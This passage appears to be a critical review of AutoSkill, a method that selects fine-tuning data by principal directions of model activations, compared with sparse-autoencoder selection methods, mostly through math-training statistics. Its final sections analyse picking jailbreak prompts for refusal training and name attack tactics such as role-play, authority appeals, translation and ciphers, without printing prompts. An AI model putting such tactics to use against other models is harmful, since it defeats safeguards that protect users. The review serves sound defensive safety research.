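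The figure also isn't a count of skills. If half of a pool were calculus and half combinatorics, one large component could separate them however many skills the solutions used. The size of a component is also a poor guide to its usefulness. The negative pole of Llama's eighth direction did best in training, but if the first five directions hold 90% of the variance, the eighth can hold at most 3.3%, because the sixth and seventh are at least as large and all three have to fit in the remaining 10%.

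Salfati compared the 128 directions with the most variance in the middle of Mistral 7B, another open model, with the 128 directions there that best predict the final layer's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%. But the predictive directions explained only 23% more of the final output than the high-variance ones, in relative terms, so the high-variance directions still contained much of the information that the later layers use.

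### Subject labels and text embeddings

Kang and colleagues also labelled the traces by subject and plotted them along the first two directions. Number theory and calculus separated fairly well along the second direction, as one would expect from its description, but the subjects did not separate along the first. They conclude that human labels miss the most prominent pattern in the activations.

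This is surprising, because GPT-5 described the two poles of Llama's first direction partly by subject, as continuous and discrete mathematics. Both observations can be true if GPT-5 was given only the traces with extreme scores. For example, suppose there are equally many calculus and combinatorics traces, and their scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres one standard deviation apart. A cut at the midpoint would sort only 69% of the traces correctly, so the subjects would look mixed on a plot. But among traces more than three standard deviations above the midpoint, 96% would be calculus. A label based on the extremes would therefore be misleading for most of the pool.

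The plot also doesn't establish how much the scores depend on the subject. The share of the variance in scores that lies between subjects is a better measure, and in this example it is 20%. A low share on the first direction would be much stronger evidence for Kang and colleagues' conclusion than a plot.

Their other comparison uses text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. They embedded the same 50,000 traces and grouped them with k-means, a method that assigns each text to the nearest of k centres. To measure how distinct the groups were, they used the silhouette score, which for each text is

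s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other texts in its group and b is the average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. They tried two to ten groups, and the best average was 0.056, with eight groups. A standard textbook on cluster analysis treats anything below 0.25 as a sign of no substantial structure. Kang and colleagues conclude that their skills do not correspond to structures in text embeddings.

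We think this goes too far, because the silhouette score can be close to zero even when a single direction separates two groups almost perfectly. Suppose an embedding has 384 numbers, each with a standard deviation of one within a group, and the centres of two groups lie four standard deviations apart along one direction. Sorting the texts by their position along that direction would put about 98% of them in the right group. But the other 383 dimensions add so much to every distance that the typical distance between two texts is √768, or 27.7, within a group and √784, or 28, between groups. The silhouette score is therefore only about 0.01.

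AutoSkill identifies directions, so the fair comparison is to run PCA on the embeddings too and check whether the leading components predict the AutoSkill scores. If they do, much of what AutoSkill finds is available from the text without Llama's activations.

### Topic, length and difficulty

GPT-5's descriptions give some reason to suspect that the directions reflect topic. The contrasts they list include a difference in mathematical subject for eight of Llama's ten directions and all five of Qwen's. Six of Llama's directions also have a difference between elementary and advanced work, and three have a difference in length. If a direction reflects only one of these properties, a person could select the same data by subject, difficulty or word count, and there would be little reason to call the direction a model-native skill.

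Length can produce a direction even though AutoSkill averages over tokens. Suppose the first p tokens of every trace, where the solver sets up the problem, have average activation u, and the rest have average activation w. Then a trace of n tokens has the average

a = w + (p/n)(u − w)

If the opening is 200 tokens long (p = 200), it makes up half of a 400-token trace but only 2.5% of an 8,000-token one. Traces that are otherwise identical would therefore be spread along u − w according to their length, and PCA would find that direction. Cutting all traces to the same length before averaging would remove this effect.

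Kang and colleagues already have some of the data for a first check. They had a small Qwen model rate every trace for difficulty as part of a rival method of choosing training data, and the tokens in each trace are easy to count. They could correlate both measures with the scores on each direction. But correlations in the existing pool can't fully separate the explanations, because subject, difficulty, length and method tend to be related. Olympiad geometry, for instance, is usually hard and needs long proofs.

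A cleaner test would use the same problems solved in different ways:

| Problem | Symbolic derivation | Structural argument |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics: the binomial coefficients C(n,0) to C(n,n) add up to 2ⁿ | Expand (1 + 1)ⁿ | Count the subsets of a set with n elements |
| Calculus: the integral of x³ from −1 to 1 is zero | Evaluate x⁴/4 at both ends | The left half cancels the right by symmetry |

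With many such problems, and with solutions of equal length, one could split each trace's score into parts:

score = overall average + topic effect + method effect + interaction + remainder

If Llama's first direction reflects method, the symbolic solutions should score higher in both rows. If it reflects topic, the scores should differ between rows but hardly within them. Both solutions in a row answer the same problem, so the problem's subject and difficulty can't explain a difference between their scores. One solution could still be harder to follow than the other, so how hard each is to follow would need to be rated separately.

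*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) had each model write 20 programs in every programming language in its corpus, so that the function computed and the language varied independently. It then split the variance of the activations at each layer between function and language. In the tested models, function accounted for more of the variance in the middle layers, and language accounted for more in the layers before and after. In a control model, language accounted for more at every layer. This shows that activations can represent what a piece of work does separately from its surface form.

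### Which layers dominate

AutoSkill does not rescale the layers before joining them, so a layer whose values vary ten times as widely contributes a hundred times the variance. This explains why later layers make up more of each direction, and why the directions mostly describe those layers.

If mathematics behaves like programming, surface form matters less in the middle layers, so AutoSkill may give too little weight to the layers where a skill is easiest to tell apart from its wording. The weaker match between the middle-layer and all-layer directions fits this concern. This evidence is only suggestive, because the programming result comes from other models and another kind of task.

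Directions derived from the earliest layers matched well, even though these layers contribute least to the joined vector. Kang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the same pattern runs through the whole model. But activations in the earliest layers depend heavily on the individual tokens, so their average over a trace is close to a tally of its words and symbols. If this tally gives nearly the same directions, vocabulary might explain much of what AutoSkill finds. Two simple changes would help check this. One is to divide each layer's activations by their overall spread before joining them, and the other is to run the test with paired solutions on the middle layers alone.

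## Choosing fine-tuning data by derived skill

If a derived direction describes a skill, training a model on examples from one end of that direction should change what the model can do more than training on random examples would. Kang and colleagues tested this with their 50,000 mathematics traces. For each direction, they ranked the traces by cosine similarity with it, fine-tuned one copy of the model on the top 25,000 and another on the bottom 25,000, and compared both with a copy trained on a random 25,000. They used ten directions for Llama3-8B, giving 20 training sets, and five for Qwen2.5-3B, giving ten.

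Each copy trained on its traces once. This took about 195 weight updates for Llama and 98 for Qwen, because Qwen's batches were larger. Kang and colleagues then measured Pass@1 on three tests: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500, and AMC (harder problems from American competitions).

| Model | Training traces | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 23.00 | 44.25 | 6.48 | 24.58 |
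| Llama3-8B | Random half | 41.38 | 69.00 | 11.75 | 40.71 |
| Llama3-8B | Hardest half | 45.50 | 70.62 | 15.21 | 43.77 |
| Llama3-8B | AutoSkill | 49.25 | 70.75 | 15.36 | 45.12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 44.37 | 56.62 | 17.46 | 39.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Random half | 51.50 | 70.46 | 20.25 | 47.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hardest half | 50.00 | 67.00 | 21.75 | 46.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Without near-duplicates | 53.25 | 71.75 | 22.25 | 49.08 |
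| Qwen2.5-3B | AutoSkill | 54.75 | 73.43 | 23.64 | 50.61 |

The "hardest half" is the half that the small Qwen model rated as more difficult. Selecting it was one of several simple rules compared with AutoSkill. It was the best of these rules for Llama, but for Qwen it did worse than random selection, and removing near-duplicates worked best. AutoSkill beat the best rule by 1.35 points for Llama and 1.53 for Qwen. Another comparison used a reward model, which is a model trained to grade solutions. Llama averaged 40.58 after training on the traces that the reward model graded highest, which was no better than random selection.

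The paper's abstract reports larger improvements, up to 20% on MATH-500 and 41% on AMC, because it gives relative gains. Llama's rise on MATH-500 from 41.38 to 49.25 is 7.87 percentage points, or 19% of its starting score, and a Qwen run with 10,000 traces gained 21.5%. The 41% matches Llama's rise on AMC from 11.75 to 16.56, which is 4.81 points, or about four problems out of 83. That rise comes from the pole labelled "applied, geometry, numeric". AutoSkill's result in the table comes from a different pole, which gained 31% on AMC.

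Most of the improvement over the original Llama comes from fine-tuning on any of these traces. Random traces raise the average by 16.1 points, and choosing them adds at most another 4.4. Some of the 16.1 may have little to do with mathematics. In a smaller experiment, four passes through 1,000 random traces raised GSM8K from 44.25 to 75.96, a higher score than after training on 25,000 traces. Four passes amount to only about 31 updates, which is hardly enough to teach a model grade-school arithmetic. Llama more probably learned to work through a problem at length and to present the answer in the form that the checking program expects. AutoSkill should therefore be judged against the random half rather than the original model.

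### Picking a direction with cheap trials

Nobody knows in advance which of the 20 poles will yield good training data. Testing each with a full training run would take a lot of compute, so Kang and colleagues use smaller trials as proxies. In a pilot run, they fine-tune the model on about 1,000 traces from a pole and test it. Alternatively, they steer the model towards the pole with a strength of 0.2 and measure the change in its score. AutoSkill's reported result uses the pole with the best pilot score.

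Across all 20 Llama poles, both proxies' scores correlated with the full runs' scores on MATH-500. Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation, was 0.73 for the pilots and 0.68 for steering. Rank correlations were slightly lower, at 0.68 and 0.62. The pilot scores account for about half of the variance in the final scores (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

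These figures allow a rough estimate of what the procedure delivers. The 20 final MATH-500 scores have a mean of 44.0 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The best of 20 pilots should lie about 1.9 standard deviations above the average pilot, so the expected score of its full run is

44.0 + 0.73 × 1.9 × 2.6 ≈ 47.6

That is 6.2 points above the random half. The actual result of 49.25 was a little better than one should expect from repeating the procedure.

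The pilots take less compute than 20 full runs, but with four passes through 1,000 traces each, they still process 80,000 traces in total, over three times as many as the final run. Steering avoids separate training for each pole, but it may still require some training. The unsteered score in the steering experiments, 41.38 ± 0.50, is identical to the score of Llama after fine-tuning on random traces, whereas the original Llama scored 23.0. Kang and colleagues therefore seem to have steered the fine-tuned model, in which case steering needs one full training run first.

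### How much of the gain is due to the skill

The average gain over random traces is 1.8 points across all 20 Llama sets and 0.3 points across the ten Qwen sets, four of which did worse than random. So most of AutoSkill's advantage comes from picking a good pole, and how it is picked matters a great deal.

Kang and colleagues scored the proxies on MATH-500, which is also one of the final tests, and they describe no separate questions for choosing a direction. They seem to have chosen the pole using the same questions they then used to report its success. This would inflate the result, because some poles will happen to suit those questions.

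The comparison with the hardest half shows where this could matter. AutoSkill leads by 3.75 points on MATH-500, the test used to choose the pole, but by only 0.13 on GSM8K and 0.15 on AMC. An innocent explanation is that the data chosen through the pilots is suited to MATH-style problems. An easy check would be to choose the pole using some of the thousands of MATH problems outside MATH-500, then test it on MATH-500.

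Kang and colleagues probably used only 100 questions each from MATH-500 and GSM8K, whose full test has 1,319. Allowing for dropped decimals, all 40 scores on these tests for Llama's 20 sets are multiples of 0.125 points. A hundred questions with eight attempts each would produce steps of that size, whereas 500 questions with eight attempts each would produce steps of 0.025 points.

With so few questions, small differences could easily be due to chance. Suppose that the effect of changing the training set on the chance of solving a problem varies between problems with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average change over 100 problems then has a standard error of 25/√100 = 2.5 points, and the average over all three tests has a standard error of about 1.5. A gain of 7.87 on MATH-500 would be hard to explain by chance if Kang and colleagues had tried only one pole, but chance could easily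 explain a lead of 1.35 over the hardest half.

However, they tried 20 poles. The average gains of the 20 sets have a mean of 1.8 points and a standard deviation of 1.6. If all the sets were equally good and their scores varied this much by chance alone, the best should still show a gain of about 4.7. The actual best is 4.4, so the size of the best result is no evidence that its direction is special.

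The correlation between pilots and full runs is better evidence that the sets differ, because roughly the same poles do well in separate training runs. Using the same questions twice could again explain part of the correlation, but chance in training alone wouldn't produce it.

For nine of Llama's ten directions, the halves at both poles beat the random half. This is surprising because the two halves make up the whole pool, so they can't both consist of better-than-average traces. Perhaps a model learns more from a narrower set of traces, whichever set it is, or perhaps the random sets happened to do badly. The reported spread of ±0.61 makes the second explanation less likely, if that spread comes from several random draws. In Qwen, both halves beat random for only two of the five directions.

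An experiment with text embeddings suggests that narrowing the training set is not enough by itself to improve results. Kang and colleagues split the 50,000 traces by their embeddings into two clusters of about 25,000 each and trained Llama on each cluster. The resulting models averaged 35.25 and 38.75, both below the 40.71 for random selection. The researchers also trained Llama on each of eight smaller clusters of 4,000 to 7,350 traces. Those models averaged between 29.1 and 34.3, and none beat a model trained on a random set of similar size by as much as one point.

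They conclude that the gains come "exclusively from activation patterns". But this experiment, like the silhouette scores, is weakened by comparing clusters with directions. A fairer experiment would split the pool along the principal components of the embeddings and use pilots to choose among the halves. Repeating this with random directions in Llama's activations would show whether PCA contributes anything beyond the pilots.

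### What the best pole contains

For Llama, the pole labelled "speculative, ad hoc reasoning" has the best average, although that sounds like something to remove from training data. The label describes only the most extreme traces, and most of the 25,000 in the training set may look ordinary.

It may help to look at what this set leaves out. The opposite half leans towards "rigorous, well-posed higher maths", and none of the three tests covers university-level theory. Other successful poles have a similarly practical flavour:

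| Llama pole | Gain in average over random |
|---|---|
| Speculative, ad hoc reasoning | +4.41 |
| Procedural calculus, computational | +4.40 |
| Applied, geometry, numeric | +4.10 |
| Elementary numeric computation | +4.05 |
| Rigorous, well-posed higher maths | +0.29 |
| Long rigorous proofs | +0.18 |
| Simple algebraic computations | +0.09 |
| Procedural geometry derivations | −0.31 |

So AutoSkill may help mainly by removing material irrelevant to the tests, which a filter on subject or level could also do. The pattern has exceptions, since "simple algebraic computations" gained almost nothing and "deep multi-step, proof-style" gained 3.41. The hardest half also did well, which one wouldn't expect if advanced material were the main problem. Training on traces from the same pool, filtered by level, would test the explanation.

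### Comparison with human-made data sets

Kang and colleagues claim that selecting data by their derived skills works better than selecting it by human descriptions of skills. Their comparisons use three existing data sets. People assembled two of them, s1.1 and LIMO, by hand, with about 1,000 problems in each. The third, Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training (STAT; He et al., 2025), identifies which named skills a model lacks and provides examples of them. STAT-Sel takes its examples from the MATH collection, while STAT-Syn uses new ones written by GPT-4o-mini.

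| Model and number of traces | Training set | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, about 1,000 | Random | 30.58 | 5.57 | 37.79 |
| Llama3-8B, about 1,000 | s1.1, solutions by Gemini | 17.00 | 4.50 | 22.08 |
| Llama3-8B, about 1,000 | s1.1, solutions by DeepSeek | 30.25 | 8.00 | 38.42 |
| Llama3-8B, about 1,000 | LIMO | 22.75 | 9.25 | 33.42 |
| Llama3-8B, about 1,000 | AutoSkill | 34.50 | 6.75 | 39.58 |
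| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 | Random | 50.00 | 20.00 | 52.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 | STAT-Sel | 31.00 | 7.00 | 29.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 | STAT-Syn | 59.00 | 25.00 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 | AutoSkill | 60.75 | 28.01 | 57.75 |

AutoSkill has the best average in both groups, but it leads the strongest rival by only 1.16 points in Llama and 1.42 in Qwen. LIMO and the DeepSeek version of s1.1 both beat it on AMC. The Llama comparison uses the same number of traces as a pilot run, so AutoSkill's entry may be the winning pilot. If so, it is the best of 20 attempts on MATH-500, while its rivals had one attempt each.

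These data sets differ in both the skills they cover and who wrote their solutions, and the second difference can matter more. The two versions of s1.1 have the same problems, yet their averages differ by over 16 points. Kang and colleagues attribute STAT-Sel's poor result to its short solutions, whereas AutoSkill draws on long solutions by strong reasoning models.

The comparison therefore can't show that choosing data by derived skill works better than choosing it by named skill. Showing that would require applying both methods to the same traces. Kang and colleagues have already labelled their pool by subject, so they could train on the calculus traces, the number theory traces and so on, with as many pilot runs for the subjects as for the poles.

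### Skills from another model

Kang and colleagues found that Llama's skills worked about as well as Qwen's own for choosing Qwen's training data. Qwen averaged 50.78 with Llama's skills and 50.61 with its own. If the right set of skills depends on the model, Llama's should have worked worse. Kang and colleagues take the result to mean that models share some patterns, which still differ from the categories people use, and they consider it compatible with their main claim.

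In the table behind this comparison, the row for Llama's skills is identical in all four columns to the result for one of Qwen's poles, "exploratory geometric proofs", while the row for Qwen's skills matches none of the ten results for Qwen's poles. The simplest explanation is that the two labels are swapped. If so, Qwen's own skills did better by 0.17 points, which is still negligible, but the main result for Qwen, AutoSkill's 50.61 in the comparison with simple rules, came from Llama's directions. If Kang and colleagues instead copied the wrong row into the table, the real score for Llama's skills is missing and the two sets of skills can't be compared.

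A second duplicate appears among Llama's own results. "Advanced, exploratory, long" and "concise analytic identities" have the same scores on all three tests, to two decimal places, although their labels describe very different traces. At least one of these sets of scores is probably a copying error. Leaving one out raises the mean gain over the 20 sets only from 1.8 to 1.9. The revised version of the paper still contains both duplicates.

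Other results suggest that the two models do benefit from different data. Selecting for high difficulty raised Llama's score by 3.06 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.15. Selecting for "elementary numeric computation", a pole that the two models share, raised Llama's score by 4.05 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.92. This supports running the pilots on the model one wants to train. It doesn't show that the directions have to come from that model, because one can sort the traces by a direction from Llama and then run a pilot on Qwen to learn which end is useful.

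### Selecting data with sparse autoencoders

The many narrow features of an SAE allow other ways of choosing data, such as covering as many features as possible.

Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, use SAE features to organise data for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers and needs no example solutions. In the version they mainly use, GRPO, the model writes several answers to a problem, a checking program gives each a reward r, and each answer gets an advantage:

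Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem at that point.

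SAERL starts by estimating how each problem would change the model. It has a small model answer the problem, takes the gradient at each token of the answers, and measures how much of the gradient lies along each SAE feature. The result is a vector g for each problem. Its length reflects how strong the training signal is, and its direction reflects which features the training would affect.

SAERL then goes through the problems from the longest g to the shortest. It keeps a problem only if its g has a cosine similarity below a threshold with the g of every problem already kept, so it drops a problem when a stronger one would have a similar effect. Problems that the small model always gets wrong have a g of zero, so this procedure would never select them. SAERL adds them back, since the model should eventually learn to solve them. The final selection contains about 43% of the 103,022 problems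 in the pool.

SAERL also uses SAE activations to order the training problems. It sorts the selected problems into ten clusters and arranges each cluster from easy to hard, using a difficulty score learned from 3,000 labelled problems. Each batch of 128 comes mostly from one cluster, with a few problems swapped for ones from another. Swapping eight worked better than swapping none, four, 16 or 32.

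Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 49.5 over six mathematics tests after ordinary GRPO on all the data and 52.6 after SAERL. SAERL also reached a fixed target accuracy in an average of 310 training steps, compared with 537 for GRPO. The 7B model's average rose from 60.0 to 61.9. Jing and colleagues describe the gains as 3.1% and 1.9%, but these are percentage points, unlike the percentages in the AutoSkill abstract.

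A good part of the gains comes from AIME24, a test of only 30 problems. Both models solved two more of these problems, which raised their AIME24 scores by 6.7 points and their averages across the six tests by 1.1 points. Without AIME24, the gain is 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger.

Jing and colleagues also compared representations while keeping the procedure the same, which Kang and colleagues did not do. Data selection alone gave an average of 52.4 with gradients measured along SAE features and 50.8 with gradients of the ordinary activations. For ordering and batching, the averages were 52.5 with SAE activations and 50.3 with ordinary ones. They attribute the difference to superposition, meaning that ordinary activations mix many concepts in the same dimensions. They did not include PCA in the comparison.

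The choice of data seems to transfer between models here as well. The SAE for selection came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the SAE for ordering from Qwen3-1.7B, and the resulting sequence still helped the 7B model. This run did not use an SAE from the 7B model itself, so it didn't test whether that model's own features would have worked better. A practical advantage is that the larger model doesn't have to answer any problems during selection. Encoding the whole pool with the SAE took about one hour on a single GPU.

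### Covering many features

In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to select a small but varied set of instruction-following examples for supervised fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a feature as present in an example when its activation exceeded 10.

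Their simpler method, SAE-GreedSelect, goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps a list C of the features covered so far. If F is the set of features in the next example, the method selects the example when

|C ∪ F| > |C|

that is, when it adds at least one new feature. For instance, if C contains features 1, 2, 3 and 4, an example with features 3 and 5 gets in, but one with features 1 and 2 does not.

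A second method, SAE-SimScale, allows more overlap so that it can select larger sets. It accepts an example when |C ∩ F| / |C| is below 0.8. As printed, this rule can hardly work as intended, because C keeps growing. After a while no single example can contain 80% of C, so the method would accept every remaining example, longest first. Yang and colleagues probably used a different denominator in their code, since their results differ from those of selecting the longest instructions.

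They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the selected examples and tested it on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. The most striking result is for WizardLM, a collection of 70,000 examples. With 3,000 examples from SAE-GreedSelect, the model followed 50.96% of the instructions under the looser of two scoring rules. Training on all 70,000 gave 52.04%. The best rival selection of 3,000, a method called #InsTag that looks for new intentions in the instructions, gave 46.16%. (The text of the paper credits the 50.96 to SAE-SimScale, but in the table that method has 44.24.)

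Another baseline selects an example only if its raw activations are not too similar to those of the examples already chosen. It scored 44.48, so SAE features did better than raw activations here too. The advantage of SAE features shrank with more data. At 5,000 examples, the two SAE methods scored 48.20 and 48.44, and choosing the longest instructions scored 47.72. The two sizes are hard to compare, though, because the model trained for only five passes over the larger set instead of 15.

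One of the largest gains is doubtful. For 1,000 examples from Alpaca, another collection, the main table reports 44.89 for SAE-GreedSelect and 35.37 for choosing the longest instructions, a lead of 9.5 points. A later table comparing SAEs gives 37.53 for the same method and data, which would reduce the lead to about two points. The set-up is presumably the same, because the scores for 3,000 examples match exactly between the two tables.

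Yang and colleagues also found that the number of active features has a correlation of 0.92 with text length. A method that looks for many features will therefore tend to select long examples, and part of the diversity it measures is length. They partly address this by comparing the SAE methods with selecting the longest instructions or the longest responses, and the SAE methods usually do better. However, the main table doesn't include random selection, so it is unclear how much any of these methods improves on choosing examples at random.

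Like the other two methods, this one works with features from a model other than the one being trained. Yang and colleagues used an SAE from Llama-3.1 to choose data for Llama-2 and Gemma-2. Replacing it with an SAE from Gemma made little consistent difference. It lowered the looser score from 37.53 to 35.25 with 1,000 examples and raised it from 43.65 to 43.88 with 3,000. Across all three studies, activations are useful for sorting examples, but there is little evidence that they must come from the model being trained.

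### Predicting the effect of training data

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) predicts unwanted changes that training data will cause in a model's character. It starts from named traits, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. For each trait, it computes the difference between the model's mean activations on answers written when told to show the trait and on answers written when told to avoid it.

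To judge a training set before using it, they compare each example answer with the answer that the model would have written by itself:

ΔP = average of [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]·v

Here x is the prompt, y is the training answer, y′ is the model's own answer, h is the average activation over an answer, and v is the trait vector, scaled to length one. A large positive ΔP means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so training on them should push the model towards it.

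They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data sets that showed a trait openly and on others that only contained mistakes, for example in medical advice or mathematics. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait vector, the more strongly the model then tended to show the trait (r between 0.76 and 0.97). ΔP, which is available before training, also predicted the trait, even for single examples. Models trained on the examples with the highest ΔP from a large collection of real conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples.

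Subtracting the score of Llama's own answer would be useful for AutoSkill too. A trace can score high on the calculus direction because its problem is about calculus, and Llama's answer might score just as high. The difference between the two scores would measure how far the trace departs from what Llama already does on the same problem, but computing it would require Llama to solve all 50,000 problems first.

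## Choosing safety training examples by their activations

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues use activations to assemble a varied training set, whereas in the mathematics experiment they chose examples from one end of a skill direction. They want to teach a model to refuse jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. They can include only 50 to 100 prompts, so they have to choose which ones.

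The pool contains 1,494 prompts from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Some prompts use role-play or an appeal to authority, while others translate the request or hide it in a cipher or in code. Kang and colleagues chose Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model from 2023, because its safety training is weak, which makes the effect of further training easier to see.

The researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt at layer 15, and use PCA to reduce it to 25 numbers that keep 73% of the variance. They don't label these components or do pilot runs on them, and use them only to measure how far apart two prompts are. So the experiment tests whether activations are a good measure of similarity between prompts, but provides little evidence about whether a single component is a skill.

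### Overlap between attack families

Kang and colleagues plot the prompts along the first two components and find that prompts from different papers often lie close together, even when they are worded very differently. They conclude that such prompts are partly redundant and that a training set should cover the activation space instead of a list of attack categories.

The plot is weak evidence for this because it shows only two of the 25 components. Two families could coincide on both and still lie far apart on any of the other 23. A "family" is also just the prompts from one paper, and papers can share a technique. For example, two of the 32 papers rely on translating requests into other languages, so their prompts would probably overlap under any comparison. Training a classifier to predict the source paper from all 25 components would be more informative. If it did little better than guessing,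 the families would really overlap.

Other papers provide some evidence that attacks have something in common. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a detector that gives six attack families nearly identical scores, mostly between 2 and 5, while harmless prompts score around −1.5. But the detector was built to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so its scores need not reflect differences between the families. In *ARMOR* (2025), researchers left three attack strategies, about a fifth of the strategy-based examples, out of a model's training data. The model still resisted those strategies better than models trained with two rival methods. The rival methods differ in more than their data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of shared structure, but it suggests that a training set need not include every attack strategy.

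### Farthest-point sampling

To spread the selection over the activation space, Kang and colleagues use farthest-point sampling. It starts from one prompt and repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from everything chosen so far:

next prompt = the i outside S with the largest value of min |zᵢ − zⱼ|, taken over all j in S

Here S is the set chosen so far and zᵢ holds the 25 numbers for prompt i. Suppose the prompts were points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and we choose three, starting with 0. The second choice is 10, the farthest point from 0. The remaining points 1, 2 and 9 are then 1, 2 and 1 away from their nearest chosen point, so the third choice is 2. Every point is now within 1 of a chosen point.

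Farthest-point sampling is a quick approximation to the k-center problem, which is to choose k points so that the largest distance from any point to its nearest chosen point is as small as possible. The largest distance under this method is at most twice the smallest possible, a guarantee that *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) also mentions. The toy case reaches that limit with a budget of two. The method picks 0 and 10, which leaves the point 2 at a distance of 2, whereas picking 1 and 9 would leave every point within 1 of a chosen point.

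The k-center objective favours outliers, a weakness that Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*. If the toy case had another point at 50, the method would pick it second. In a pool of jailbreaks, the outliers may be prompts with unusual encodings or strings of random characters. Including a few of them is useful if future attacks look similar, but otherwise they use up part of a small budget.

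### Refusals at each budget

Each training set combines the chosen jailbreaks with twice as many ordinary harmless requests. The target answer to every jailbreak is one of 20 standard refusals. Kang and colleagues then test the model on about 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and on 2,000 "composed" queries that each combine two to five named tactics. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and the result is the number of explicit refusals:

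| Jailbreaks in training | WildJailbreak: AutoSkill | WildJailbreak: random | Composed: AutoSkill | Composed: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

AutoSkill leads in all 12 comparisons, but always by less than two percentage points. With a budget of 100 prompts, it leads by 37 refusals on WildJailbreak and 35 on the composed set. If we interpolate between the rows, AutoSkill needs about 92 prompts to match 100 random ones on WildJailbreak, and about 97 on the composed set. Adding prompts has a much larger effect than selecting them with AutoSkill. Going from 50 to 100 random prompts raises refusals on the composed set by 736.

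The table doesn't support Kang and colleagues' claim that the gains are "most pronounced in the low-budget regime". On both tests, the absolute lead is largest at 100 prompts, the highest budget. The relative lead on WildJailbreak is largest at 50 prompts (13%), but on the composed set it is smallest there (3%).

Refusals on WildJailbreak also jump strangely between 50 and 60 prompts. They rise by about 250 with either selection method, while the next ten prompts add only 14 with one method and 3 with the other. The content of ten extra examples is unlikely to have taught the model that much. A change in the number of weight updates may explain the jump, in which case small details of training matter more here than the choice of prompts.

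Kang and colleagues report one number per setting, with no repeat runs or error bars. If the answers were independent, the difference between two models at a budget of 100 would have a standard error of about 27 refusals on WildJailbreak and 32 on the composed set, so leads of 37 and 35 could easily be chance. Using the same queries for both models should make the true error smaller, but this calculation leaves out variation between random draws and between training runs.

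Winning all 12 comparisons is better evidence than any single lead, but weaker than 12 independent wins would be. Each trained model appears in two comparisons. Farthest-point sampling also keeps its earlier choices as the budget grows, so if every run starts from the same prompt, each larger set contains the smaller ones. If the random sets grew in the same way, one unlucky draw at the start would have affected all six random sets. Repeating the experiment with, say, ten random draws would settle much of this, and should take little compute with so few training examples.

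We also don't know how many of these queries the model refused before training, because the table has no row for the original model. Results could differ for a model with stronger safety training, which would already refuse many of the prompts in the pool.

### Random choice and attack categories

The paper's abstract contrasts covering model-native skills with "textual diversity", and the main text with surface taxonomies. But the experiment compares AutoSkill only with random selection. A random sample doesn't balance categories or maximise the variety of the text, so the claim against those methods remains largely untested.

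Balancing by category could make a difference at these budgets. If the 32 families were equally large, a random sample of 50 would miss six or seven of them on average, and a sample of 100 would miss about one. Taking one or two prompts from each family would avoid this without using activations. AutoSkill's sets may have done better only because they included more families, which could be checked by counting the families in each set. Kang and colleagues could also have balanced the prompts by tactic, since they already had the dictionary of named tactics behind the composed test. Text embeddings would be another useful comparison, as with the mathematics traces.

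Arabelly and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for general instruction tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on 20,000 to 45,000 examples chosen from a pool of 90,000 and measured its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaging over three runs:

| Selection method | 20,000 examples | 30,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.67 | 46.28 | 47.85 |
| k-center on hidden states | 45.83 | 46.47 | 47.74 |
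| Equal numbers per task | 45.83 | 46.25 | 48.63 |
| More from low-confidence tasks | 47.88 | 48.34 | 48.46 |

Covering the activation space was no better than random choice. The last method starts from human task labels and takes more examples from tasks where the model gives its own answers a low probability. It gained about two points at the two smaller sizes, where taking equal numbers of examples from each task did not help. No method was consistently best on a second test, which measured reasoning. The budgets here are much larger and the goal is different, but the result suggests that combining human categories with a signal from the model may work better than replacing the categories.

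### Variety in other safety training data

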